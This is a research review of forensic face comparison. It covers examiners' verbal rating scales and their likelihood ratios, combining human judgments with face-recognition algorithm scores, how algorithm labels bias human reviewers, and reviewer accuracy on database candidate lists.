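| Rating | Same-person pairs (684 judgments) | Different-person pairs (456 judgments) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 158 (23.1%) | 4 (0.9%) | 26 |
| +2 | 197 (28.8%) | 24 (5.3%) | 5.5 |
| +1 | 182 (26.6%) | 34 (7.5%) | 3.6 |

The four mistaken +3 ratings were for four different pairs, so no single misleading pair caused them all. With so few errors, the ratio for +3 is uncertain. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 100, but a value in the thousands would be very hard to reconcile with these data.

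The +2 that all six examiners gave A and B in the exercise by Dutot and colleagues would correspond to a likelihood ratio of only 5.5 on this count. If the images were equally likely beforehand to show one person or two, that ratio would leave about a 15 percent chance that they showed two. Yet the agency that calls +2 strong support describes other possibilities as "very small". Another agency gives +2 when the similar characteristics outweigh the dissimilar ones, without mentioning how common those characteristics are. The agencies' examiners may be better than those in the three-month study, or their images may be easier to compare, but two comparisons are too few to show either.

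Morrison (2025) objected to the group's earlier work on firearms examiners, arguing that a model based on many examiners' pooled answers may not represent any one of them. Aggadi and colleagues reply that they want to test the verbal scales, not calculate a ratio for a particular examiner or case. This is a fair answer because agencies give all their examiners the same scale.

A bigger problem is that the three-month study used deliberately hard different-person pairs, while in court the likelihood ratio usually compares the suspect with a random person from the relevant population. Examiners would presumably give a random stranger +3 much less often, which would make the ratio higher. The low figures are more appropriate when the suspect comes from a candidate list, where the wrong faces are also hard to rule out.

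Aggadi and colleagues conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude. The data support this conclusion for difficult comparisons. The true ratios could be much higher for easier ones, but the agencies have not published studies that would justify the numbers or words on their scales. The researchers do not recommend giving juries the ratios instead, because laypeople struggle to interpret them.

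### What a second examiner can catch

A defender of written reasons could reply that they do not have to be a true record of thought, as long as another person can check them. Mathematicians often guess a result and find the proof later, and nobody rejects the proof for that reason.

A colleague can check some of what an examiner writes. In the exercise by Dutot and colleagues, examiners at one agency thought enough of the brow ridge was visible to compare the forehead, while the other four agencies marked the forehead as not visible. Another examiner could look at the photographs and decide who was right. One agency ignores hair color and texture because it considers them unreliable, so a colleague there could strike out any entry based on them. A reader could also spot a missing component, a shadow described as a mole, or a broad neck that the first examiner attributed to age too readily.

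A list of facial features does not establish that two images show the same person in the way that a proof establishes its result. In the comparison of A and C, the six examiners disagreed about the hair, forehead and facial marks, and one even found the outline of the face similar, but all six answered −2. Correcting one of these entries would probably not have changed anyone's opinion, because the examiners had given the doubtful features little or no weight. A colleague who had only the list of similar and dissimilar features could not have worked out why the answer was −2 rather than −1 or −3.

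The error a second examiner is least likely to find in the list of features is a false match between two people who look alike. Both may have attached earlobes, a narrow nose and a square chin, so every entry would be correct. The mistake would be underestimating how many other people fit the same description, and a second examiner who also has no data on how common the features are could easily repeat it.

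Zeinstra, Veldhuis and Spreeuwers (2016), in *Discriminating power of FISWG characteristic descriptors under different forensic use cases*, measured how much information the listed features carry by themselves. Annotators had marked the features of each face separately on photographs of 87 people, and a computer compared the resulting descriptions without using the photographs. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the rate of false matches and missed matches at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Guessing would give 50 percent.

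| Image compared with a good reference photograph | Equal error rate, all features combined |
|---|---|
| Identity card photograph | 13% |
| Cash machine camera | 22% |
| Robbery footage, larger face | 31% |
| Robbery footage, smaller face | 43% |

On the identity card photographs, the best single features were the shape of the jaw and the position of the bottom of the ear, each with an error rate of 24 percent. Counts of features such as creases and marks were almost useless, because the number that annotators could see changed with the size and quality of the image. On the identity card and cash machine images, two commercial face recognition systems of the time did better than the descriptions, but on the worst footage they were no better than guessing.

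A skilled examiner would weigh the features better than this software did, and might write down details it could not use. Even so, the list seems to leave out much of what distinguishes two faces in photographs. A second examiner should therefore compare the photographs before reading the first examiner's notes, then use the notes to trace any disagreement.

Written reasons also leave out how often their author is right. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* (Martire and van Golde, 2026) examined the reports and testimony of eleven experts in an Australian murder case that ended in a conviction in 2013. All eleven described the evidence behind their opinions, but only three gave any information about how accurately they made such judgments, and only one about whether other experts agreed. None was a facial examiner, and reporting may have improved since then, but a face comparison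 report could have the same gap. The defense could dispute what the report says about the earlobes without learning how often that examiner's +2 is wrong.

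## Averaging independent human and machine judgments

Averaging is the easiest of the four approaches to test. Researchers can average examiners' existing ratings with an algorithm's scores for the same pairs of faces, then calculate how accurate the combined judgments would have been.

### From two judgments to one score

To convert the machine's scores to the human rating scale, Phillips and colleagues use this formula:

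rescaled score = (s − s_min) ÷ (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here, s is the machine's score for one pair, s_min and s_max are its lowest and highest scores on the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. On the seven-point scale, the machine's lowest score becomes −3 and its highest becomes +3. The computer then averages the rescaled score with the person's rating of the same pair and calculates a new AUC from the averages.

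Suppose an algorithm gave the six pairs from the earlier AUC example scores between 0.1 and 0.9:

| Pair | Algorithm's score | Rescaled | Examiner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 0.5 | 0 | +3 | 1.5 |
| Same person | 0.7 | 1.5 | +2 | 1.75 |
| Same person | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Different people | 0.1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Different people | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Different people | 0.6 | 0.75 | −2 | −0.63 |

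The examiner's AUC is 0.83 and the algorithm's is 0.89, but the averages sort the pairs perfectly. The examiner was undecided about the third pair, which the algorithm scored highest. The algorithm scored the last pair too high, but the examiner's firm −2 outweighed that. If both had misjudged the same pair, averaging would not have helped.

The rescaling step is crude because it depends on the lowest and highest machine scores in the test. One unusually high score would push all the others toward the bottom of the scale and closer together, so the machine would have less influence on how those comparisons rank after averaging. An agency with a single case has no test to take the range from, so it would have to set the range beforehand from a reference collection.

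Hahn and colleagues found that super-recognizers prefer confident ratings, so an equal average also gives them extra influence. If an examiner rates a pair +2 and a super-recognizer rates it −3, the average is −0.5. The super-recognizer's judgment prevails because the rating is more extreme, although the two groups are about equally accurate.

### One examiner and one network

The three-month study, *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined each examiner's ratings with the scores from each of its four networks. It also averaged people's ratings within groups of two to ten, using 100 randomly chosen groups of each size.

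| Judgments averaged | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| One examiner | 0.93 |
| One examiner and the best network | 1.0 |
| Four examiners | 1.0 |
| Two super-recognizers | 0.98 |
| Three super-recognizers | 1.0 |
| Two reviewers | 0.93 |
| Ten reviewers | 0.98 |
| Seven fingerprint examiners | 0.94 |
| Ten students | 0.88 |

Averaging one examiner's judgments with the best network's was significantly more accurate than averaging two examiners' judgments. Adding either of the two middling networks, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.85, helped about as much as adding a second examiner. Adding the oldest, with an AUC of 0.68, did not improve accuracy. Using both 2017 networks was no better than using the best one alone.

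Averaging more people's judgments cannot fully make up for a lack of skill. The average of ten students' judgments was still less accurate than a typical examiner's judgment, presumably because many of the students misjudged the same pairs.

The perfect medians cannot show whether four examiners are better or worse than one examiner with a machine, because so many combinations pass this test without a mistake. The best network's AUC of 0.958 means that it ordered 92 of the 96 comparisons correctly, so an examiner paired with it had only four to correct. At least half of the 57 examiners corrected all four without adding a new error, which is impressive.

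Averaging also reduced confident errors. Averaging an examiner's ratings with the best network's produced fewer of them than averaging two examiners' ratings, which produced fewer than one examiner alone. Part of this reduction is arithmetic, since an average can reach +3 only if both judges give +3. An agency that wanted firm conclusions from averaged ratings would have to set a new threshold for strong support.

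Towler and colleagues found similar results with different people, different photographs and newer networks. They averaged ratings from the 2018 European proficiency test, and combinations of experts and networks reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. These mixed groups nearly always did better than groups of only people or only networks. Combining networks with each other helped little, which Towler and colleagues attribute to the networks' similar designs, training methods and training images. ArcFace, the network that agreed least with the others, gained the most from being combined with them. An agency that buys a second algorithm to check its first should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes, even if another product scores slightly higher.

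### Pairing people with each other

Many forensic laboratories already have two examiners judge each case, and the two may discuss it. The discussion seems to add little. O'Toole (2020), in *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test*, a report to the US Department of Justice, summarizes an experiment that compared people working alone, pairs who discussed each comparison, and pairs whose separate ratings a computer averaged. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and discussion had no advantage over averaging. The more accurate partner's decisions predicted how well the pairs who talked did. Averaging the ratings of eight people gave nearly perfect accuracy.

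The choice of partners matters more. Phillips and colleagues used a method from graph theory to pair all the participants in a test so that the average accuracy of the partnerships was as high as possible. On the 84 pairs of faces from the 2014 test, these partnerships had a mean AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.946 for random partners. On the twenty pairs of faces from the three-month study, the figures were 0.961 and 0.874. Some of this advantage is luck, because the researchers chose partners using the same ratings that they then scored. The method also requires everyone to have a partner, so somebody has to work with the weakest people, whereas a machine can be paired with any number of people at once.

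Averaging can improve accuracy even when all the judgments come from one person. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026), 113 people judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times in one session. Averaging a person's three answers raised the AUC by 7 percent over a single answer, while averaging the answers of three different people raised it by 11 percent. Different people's answers were less correlated (about 0.54) than one person's repeated answers (about 0.7), so a second person adds more new information. Waiting a week between attempts did not make the repeated answers more useful.

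Their results also show that averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. Three people together classified 95 percent of same-person pairs correctly, up from 85 percent for one person on the first attempt, but accuracy on different-person pairs rose only from 79 to 82 percent. The participants had become more likely to answer "same" as the session went on. The AUC does not measure this bias, so a higher AUC does not necessarily mean that three reviewers are less likely to wrongly match a suspect to a photograph.

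### When a less accurate person still helps

An average can also be less accurate than the better of the two judges. To find out when this happens, Phillips and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings from the 2014 test and the three-month study with the scores of one network. For each combination, they calculated the fusion benefit, which is the AUC of the average minus the AUC of the more accurate judge. A negative benefit means the agency would have done better to use the more accurate judge alone.

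The benefit of averaging shrank steadily as the gap between the person's AUC and the machine's grew, which the proximal accuracy rule predicts. To find how large a gap is acceptable, the researchers tried a range of limits, each time replacing the answers of anyone outside the limit with the machine's. The best limit was the one that gave the highest mean AUC for the whole group.

| | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
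|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 184 |
| Machine's AUC | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Correlation between accuracy gap and benefit | −0.90 | −0.85 |
| Best limit on the gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |
| Lowest human AUC within the limit | 0.855 | 0.770 |
| Mean AUC, everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Mean AUC, only people within the limit averaged | 0.969 | 0.975 |

On the 84-pair test, selecting people raised the mean only slightly, and the main difference was among the weakest combinations. Averaging everyone with the machine produced AUCs as low as 0.874, and 18 of 73 combinations (24.66 percent) were less accurate than the machine alone. With selection, no combination fell below the machine's AUC of 0.947.

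On the 20-pair test, averaging everyone gave a mean AUC below the machine's. An agency that gave every reviewer equal weight would have been more accurate, on average, using the machine alone. But 84 of the 184 people were students or fingerprint examiners, so a unit of trained facial examiners would probably lose less accuracy or even gain some.

The strong correlations are less surprising than they look. Most people were less accurate than the machine, so the "better judge" was usually the same machine with the same AUC. A less accurate person makes the average less accurate, which reduces the benefit. An agency can use the point at which the benefit disappears, which can be well below the machine's accuracy. A person with an AUC of 0.855 gets more than twice as many comparisons wrong as the 84-pair machine, but averaging their judgments with the machine's could still improve its results.

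### Why skill and shared errors both matter

A simple model explains why a weaker judge can help in one case and hurt in another. The numbers below illustrate the model and do not come from an experiment.

Suppose each judge forms an impression of a pair that can be written as a number, higher on average for same-person pairs. The judge's sensitivity, d, is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of pair, measured in standard deviations of the judge's random error. This is the quantity that d′ estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve, then:

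AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A machine with a sensitivity of 2.4 has an AUC of 0.955, and a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 has an AUC of 0.856.

When the computer averages the two impressions, the distance between same-person and different-person pairs becomes (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2. The random errors partly cancel. If r is the correlation between the two judges' errors, the standard deviation of the averaged error is √((1 + r) ÷ 2). Dividing the distance by this gives:

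sensitivity of the average = (d₁ + d₂) ÷ √(2(1 + r))

If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the average has a sensitivity of 3.9 ÷ √2, or 2.76. Its AUC is 0.974, clearly better than the machine's 0.955. If r is 0.5, the sensitivity is 3.9 ÷ √3, or 2.25, and the AUC is 0.944, so averaging in a reviewer of the same skill gives worse results than using the machine alone.

It follows that averaging beats the better judge only if the weaker judge's sensitivity is more than √(2(1 + r)) − 1 times the better judge's. For the machine with an AUC of 0.955, this works out as follows:

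| Error correlation | Sensitivity needed, as a share of the machine's | Reviewer's AUC needed | Largest useful gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.759 | 0.196 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.838 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.893 | 0.062 |
| 0.75 | 87% | 0.930 | 0.025 |

The 41 percent in the top row matches a threshold from earlier work on vision. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people saw two very brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person judged which display contained the patch, and the two discussed any disagreement. Pairs with similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. The researchers then secretly added noise to one person's display on some trials. When this left one partner with less than about 40 percent of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than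 the better partner did alone.

The limits that Phillips and colleagues found also fit the model. A limit of 0.188 corresponds to an error correlation close to zero, and 0.092 to one a little below 0.4. Towler and colleagues measured correlations that are consistent with this. Examiners' ratings and networks' scores had a correlation of 0.40 on same-person pairs and −0.21 on different-person pairs. The AUC depends on the average of the two, which is about 0.1. Examiners and super-recognizers agreed with each other more, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.37. These figures are rough and come from only twenty pairs, but they would explain why combining an expert's judgment with a network's worked better than combining it with another expert's.

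Better evidence comes from a task with many more images. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five neural networks sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into sixteen categories such as "bear" and "oven". The correlation between judgments was about 0.4 for a person and a network, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Pairs of one person and one network were often the most accurate, but only when the two were fairly close in skill. If their errors were unrelated, the pair could tolerate a larger gap in skill, but a large enough gap would still cancel the advantage.

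### Giving the better judge more weight

An equal average gives a weak reviewer as much weight as a strong machine. The obvious remedy is to give the more accurate judge more weight. In the example with sensitivities of 2.4 for the machine and 1.5 for the reviewer, weights proportional to sensitivity are 62 percent for the machine and 38 percent for the reviewer. The best possible weights also depend on the correlation between the two judges' errors. At a correlation of 0.5, they are 85 percent for the machine and 15 percent for the reviewer.

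| Method | AUC, unrelated errors | AUC, error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| Equal average | 0.974 | 0.944 |
| Weighted by sensitivity | 0.977 | 0.952 |
| Best possible weights | 0.977 | 0.957 |

Weighting by skill removes most of the loss at a correlation of 0.5, and the best weights turn it into a very small gain. The proximal accuracy rule therefore depends partly on weighting the judgments equally. With the best weights, adding a reviewer never lowers accuracy in this model, because a reviewer who would contribute nothing gets a weight of zero. The weight is zero when the error correlation equals the ratio of the two sensitivities, which in the example is 1.5 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.63.

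Selecting reviewers by a cut-off is a coarse form of weighting, in which each person's judgment gets either half the weight or none. It is practical because an agency only has to decide whether each reviewer meets the cut-off, whereas finding the best weights requires good estimates of each reviewer's skill and of how much that person's errors overlap with the machine's.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate weights for human and machine judgments from cases with known answers. They reused the most distorted photographs from the study by Steyvers and colleagues, on which most of the networks were more accurate than people. Adding a person still improved every team of one or two networks. The same happened when neuroscientists and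 language models tried to tell real research findings from altered ones, although the models were slightly better at it than the scientists. The researchers deliberately left out the strongest models and the test cases on which models led by the most, because they expected people to add little to a vastly superior machine.

These methods generally work better with ratings than with yes-or-no answers. When Bahrami and colleagues let partners share their choices but not their confidence, the pairs did no better than their better member. On the photographs that Steyvers and colleagues distorted most, combining a person's category with a network's category was correct 63.6 percent of the time. Adding the person's confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 68.6 percent, and adding the network's confidence as well raised it to 72.2 percent. Yáñez and colleagues, who estimated the weights differently,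 could leave confidence out on the same photographs without any loss. But on the neuroscience task, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams of models once the researchers removed confidence. Software that shows only "match" or "no match" therefore omits information that an agency may need.

### Choosing reviewers in advance

Phillips and colleagues used the same ratings to choose each limit and to measure the benefit. Lucky guesses on several of the twenty pairs can bring a reviewer within the limit and also raise the combined score on those pairs, so selection looks more useful than it would be on new faces. A fair trial would select reviewers with one set of pairs and measure the results with another.

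The looser limit is also twice the stricter one. Under the looser limit, an agency whose machine had an AUC of 0.947 would accept reviewers with AUCs as low as 0.759, but the 84-pair test suggests that most people below 0.855 make that machine's results worse. Nobody yet knows which limit suits a given agency's images.

Even with the right limit, an agency would have to know each reviewer's skill. Carragher and Hancock report that people's scores on established face matching tests correlate at only 0.65 to 0.78 when they retake the same test. If the correlation is 0.7 and scores vary as they did in the three-month study (mean AUC 0.80, standard deviation 0.15), then as a rough estimate, a reviewer who scored 0.85 on one test would have more than a one in four chance of scoring below the 0.770 limit on the next. Longer or repeated tests would make the scores more reliable.

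The accuracy of both people and machines also depends on the images. The machine in the 84-pair test, a freely available network from 2015, had an AUC of 0.947. In the three-month study, the same network had an AUC of 0.68, and combining its ratings with an examiner's did not improve accuracy. An agency that tested its staff and software on passport photographs could therefore choose the wrong combinations for security footage.

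Database searches raise a further problem. The algorithm picks the candidates in a search, whereas it had no part in choosing the pairs in the experiments. All the candidates therefore already have high scores, and adding those scores to a reviewer's ratings may do little to separate the right person from the rest. Towler and colleagues suggest using a second network to check the matches that human experts have confirmed. The second network would have to make different mistakes from the first to be of much use.

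### Better algorithms leave less to gain

The networks in these experiments date mostly from 2015 to 2017 or are open-source systems from the following few years. Phillips and colleagues note that machines now score at or near the top of the human range even on photographs of identical twins. Suppose a current algorithm has an AUC of 0.999 on pairs where a typical examiner has 0.93, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The numbers are again only an illustration:

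| Method | Comparisons in the wrong order, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 1.0 |
| Equal average with the examiner | 2.3 |
| Best possible weights | 0.8 |

The gap in AUC is 0.069, within both limits that Phillips and colleagues found, yet the equal average more than doubles the errors. Differences in AUC shrink near the top of the scale, so a limit set with an old machine can be far too high for a new one. An agency that upgrades its software would need to test its reviewers against the new version. With the best weights, the examiner's judgment would count for about 17 percent of the average and would prevent one error in every 5,000 comparisons, which may not justify hours of expert time on each case.

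The case for averaging is probably weaker now than it was in 2018 for clear frontal photographs. It could still be strong for poor images, where the algorithm has more room to improve, but only if examiners are reasonably accurate on those images and make their mistakes on different ones than the algorithm does. None of these experiments averaged examiners' ratings with a current algorithm's scores on surveillance footage.

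### What a court would receive

An averaged score doesn't identify any features in the two photographs that a court could examine. *From understanding to justifying* partly addresses this problem for forensic evidence from opaque models, including face comparison models. It argues that an expert can justify relying on such a model by showing that it is reliable, without understanding how it reaches its output. The same argument could support an averaged score. A laboratory could calculate a likelihood ratio for the score by testing it on pairs of photographs known to show the same person or different people, as it could for an algorithm's score alone, and the defense could challenge that test.

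The laboratory would have to repeat this work for each algorithm and probably for groups of examiners with similar skill. Three months of work by 57 examiners produced only twenty pairs, so collecting enough data would be expensive.

Examiners could still write down their reasons before seeing the machine's score, but those reasons would explain only their own part of the result. If an examiner rates a pair −1 because the ears differ, and the machine's rescaled score is +2.8, the average is +0.9. The laboratory would then report some support for a match, even though the only visible features in its file would count against a match.

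## What happens when the reviewer sees the machine's answer

Few agencies average separate judgments. In most real reviews, an officer sees the algorithm's answer alongside the photographs and then makes the final decision. The usual argument for human review is that the officer will catch the algorithm's wrong answers, but in experiments with accurate software, people made more errors by overruling right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

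### How many right answers a reviewer can afford to overrule

Let p be the share of pairs the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrules. Then:

team accuracy = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c

The first part counts the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the reviewer corrects. The team is more accurate than the machine alone only if:

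w < c(1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a machine judges 1,000 pairs of faces and gets 95 percent right. A reviewer who corrects half of its 50 errors adds 25 right answers, but loses that gain by also overruling 25 of the machine's 950 right answers, or 2.6 percent.

| Machine's accuracy | Highest useful w if the reviewer catches half the errors | If the reviewer catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
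| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The relevant accuracy is the machine's accuracy on the cases the reviewer receives, which can be far lower than its overall accuracy. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cite estimates from the border agency Frontex that passport gates reject 5 to 10 percent of genuine travelers. Suppose 10,000 people use a gate, ten of them are impostors, and the gate rejects all ten along with 5 percent of the rest. The officer then receives about 510 people, and the machine is right about only ten of them, so overruling it is nearly always correct.

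Accuracy can't be the only aim, since an officer who admitted all 510 people in the same example would be right 98 percent of the time but would let in every impostor. An agency can account for this by weighting the two kinds of error differently. If a false match does ten times as much harm as a missed match, a reviewer who checks only the pairs that the machine labels as matches can overrule ten times as many correct answers before doing more harm than good. If 95 percent of those matches are correct and the reviewer catches half of the errors, the limit rises from 2.6 to 26 percent of the correct matches.

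### How a label changes a judgment

Fysh and Bindemann showed students 210 pairs of faces labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", to imitate the work of an officer who supervises passport gates. All but 15 of the pairs showed the same person twice, because impostors are rare at a border. Sixty percent of the labels were right, 20 percent were wrong and 20 percent were "unresolved". They asked one group of thirty students to ignore the labels and another thirty to check each pair carefully before deciding.

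| Instruction | Type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students were more accurate with right labels than with wrong ones, even when trying to ignore the labels. The gap looks wider in the group that checked, but the two groups did not differ reliably in their accuracy with wrong labels.

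A third group of thirty students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs and received feedback on the first 70. In the final block, where some labels were wrong, students were less accurate with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and 39 points on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is very uncertain because each student saw only one different-person pair with a wrong label in that block. An officer who has used reliable software for months might react to wrong labels in a similar way.

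A label might distract people from the faces, or it might change how much similarity they require before answering "same". Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested both explanations with 376 volunteers in Maryland, who rated twelve difficult pairs on a seven-point scale. Some volunteers saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and for each pair, half of them saw the wrong label.

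| Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers' ability to tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs, measured by d′, did not differ reliably with the label they saw. Their criterion did differ, and those who saw "same person" required less similarity before they agreed that the faces matched. Howard and colleagues told some volunteers that the labels came from a computer and others that they came from a person. The stated source made no difference, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18 percent) than a computer's (8 percent).

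The effect seems to be stronger when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. This is a problem for human review, because people rely most on the algorithm for the pairs where an agency most needs a second opinion.

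Being good with faces may not do much to protect reviewers from the influence of a verdict they have seen. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched short security videos and then decided whether a photograph showed the person they had seen. Before some of the photographs, they read a verdict that supposedly came from a super-recognizer. The verdicts influenced their decisions, and the influence did not vary with their scores on a test of face memory. However, the task relied on memory, and only one participant scored as high as a typical super-recognizer, so the study can't show whether super-recognizers resist such influence.

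### People with an accurate aid

The labels in the experiments by Fysh and Bindemann and by Howard and colleagues were wrong much more often than modern software is. Carragher and Hancock used more accurate answers in the five experiments of *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023). They took the answers from a real neural network and added a few errors to see whether anyone caught them. People with an aid that was more than 90.5 percent accurate did better than they had done without it, but on average they still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

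*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reanalyzed data from 101 of these participants. The participants' average accuracy rose from 75.8 percent alone to 85.0 percent with an aid that was 97.6 percent accurate, making two errors in 84 pairs. By the formula, they must have overruled between 13 and 15 percent of the aid's right answers, however many of its errors they caught.

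Carragher and colleagues recruited 160 Americans online for a new experiment. Each judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 after seeing the aid's answer. The aid was right on 38 of those 40 pairs, and participants knew it was 95 percent accurate. Their accuracy rose from 82.2 percent alone to 91.3 percent with the aid, which was still below the 95 percent they would have reached by accepting every answer.

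According to the published averages, participants caught 1.1 of the aid's two errors and overruled 2.6 of its 38 right answers, so c was about 56 percent and w about 7 percent. With that c, review would have been useful only if w were no higher than 2.9 percent.

Participants seem to have expected something like this. Although they knew how accurate the aid was, on average they predicted they would get 81.5 percent right with its help, and only twelve of the 160 expected to do better than the aid. Carragher and colleagues cite *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, by Bartlett and colleagues, to support the view that people make poor use of such aids.

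### Trust and skill

Before using the aid, participants in the 2024 experiment rated their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability from 0 to 10. Those whose trust exceeded their self-confidence by more tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.32). Their self-confidence hardly correlated with how accurate they were without the aid.

On the pairs that the aid got wrong, however, the 130 people who trusted it were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the 30 who did not. Without the aid, both groups had been right on about 78 percent of these pairs. The people who improved most were therefore also the worst at catching the aid's errors, and catching errors is the main reason for having a human reviewer.

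Even a reviewer who weighed the evidence perfectly would face the same trade-off. Suppose a reviewer is right 82 percent of the time when working alone, makes errors unrelated to the aid's, and knows that the aid is 95 percent accurate. The aid's answer is then 19 times as likely to be right as wrong, so the reviewer should overrule it only when the evidence in the faces favors the opposite answer by more than 19 to 1. In the bell-curve model used earlier for averaging, the reviewer would overrule 0.6 percent of the aid's right answers, catch a quarter of its errors, and raise accuracy from 95 to 95.7 percent. With an aid that is 99.9 percent accurate, the threshold rises to 999 to 1, and the reviewer would catch only about one error in 400.

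The real participants caught more than twice as many errors as this ideal reviewer would, but they also overruled more than ten times as many correct answers. If accuracy is the goal, they trusted the aid too little. If an agency tells reviewers to be more skeptical, they may catch more errors but make the results less accurate overall.

Of the 160 participants, 37 scored higher than the aid, and 15 of those judged all 40 pairs correctly. If everyone had caught the aid's errors and overruled its correct answers at the average rates, chance would have produced about three perfect scores, so some participants probably did use the aid better than others. It is harder to say who they were. People who at least equaled the aid had been more accurate on their own than the rest (85.7 against 79.2 percent), but those with perfect scores had been only about as accurate on their own as those who just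 equaled the aid. The three people who had made no errors without the aid each made at least one with it.

### What the screen shows

Agencies can also change how software presents its answers. Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments with an openly available algorithm that was about 93 percent accurate, varying what volunteers saw or how often the two faces belonged to different people.

Researchers first told 94 students that the algorithm was 95 percent accurate, that it was 70 percent accurate, or nothing about its accuracy, which in fact stayed the same. The students did about equally well in all three conditions. Of the 94, 40 beat the algorithm when they saw its advice but knew nothing about its accuracy, and 30 beat it when they saw no advice. Beating the algorithm on a block of 48 fairly easy pairs is therefore weak evidence that someone uses advice well.

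In another experiment, 75 volunteers sometimes saw a similarity percentage next to the algorithm's "match" or "mismatch". Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and only when the advice was right. They also became more certain of their decisions. The percentage did not help them notice the algorithm's errors, although the scores for wrong answers tended to lie close to its threshold.

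In the remaining experiment, the two faces belonged to different people in 50, 10 or 5 percent of pairs. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but the 78 volunteers were more inclined to answer "same" when different-person pairs were rare. That is reasonable if the only aim is to be right often, but it makes impostors harder to catch. The 5 percent condition had only two different-person pairs, so these results depend heavily on which pairs the researchers chose.

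*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lean when one pair in ten showed two different people and participants knew this. The lean was stronger when they saw a plain "match" or "mismatch" than when they saw only a similarity score. The scores did not make them more accurate overall. People who see only a score may have to judge for themselves how much it means, whereas adding a score to a verdict mostly makes the verdict look more certain.

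### Choosing from a candidate list

A database search gives the reviewer a list of faces instead of a verdict. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists that commercial software had produced from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Each list showed the eight faces most similar to an applicant, in random order and without scores. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that the applicant was not there.

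| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |
| Passport officers who reviewed such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have found no matches but still scored 50 percent, slightly more than the passport officers. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day, and some had worked at the passport office for decades, but length of service was not clearly related to accuracy. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

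Examiners overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they picked the wrong person less often. Picking the wrong person can put someone innocent under suspicion. There were only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. It is also unclear whether training or talent was responsible.

Time pressure was not the main reason for the low scores. In an earlier experiment with no time limit on each list, 36 students were right on 45 percent of lists for adults and 39 percent for children. The photographs were taken up to ten years apart, and the software had searched a huge database for lookalikes. Participants did slightly better on non-Caucasian applicants, perhaps because the database held fewer of them and so fewer close lookalikes.

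White and colleagues point out that tests of search software leave out these human errors. In a US government test, the software put the right person among its top eight candidates about 90 percent of the time. If reviewers are right about half the time, the software and reviewers together may find only about 45 percent of the people they are looking for. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different databases. In real passport work, matches are much rarer than in this experiment, which may make reviewers more likely to overlook them.

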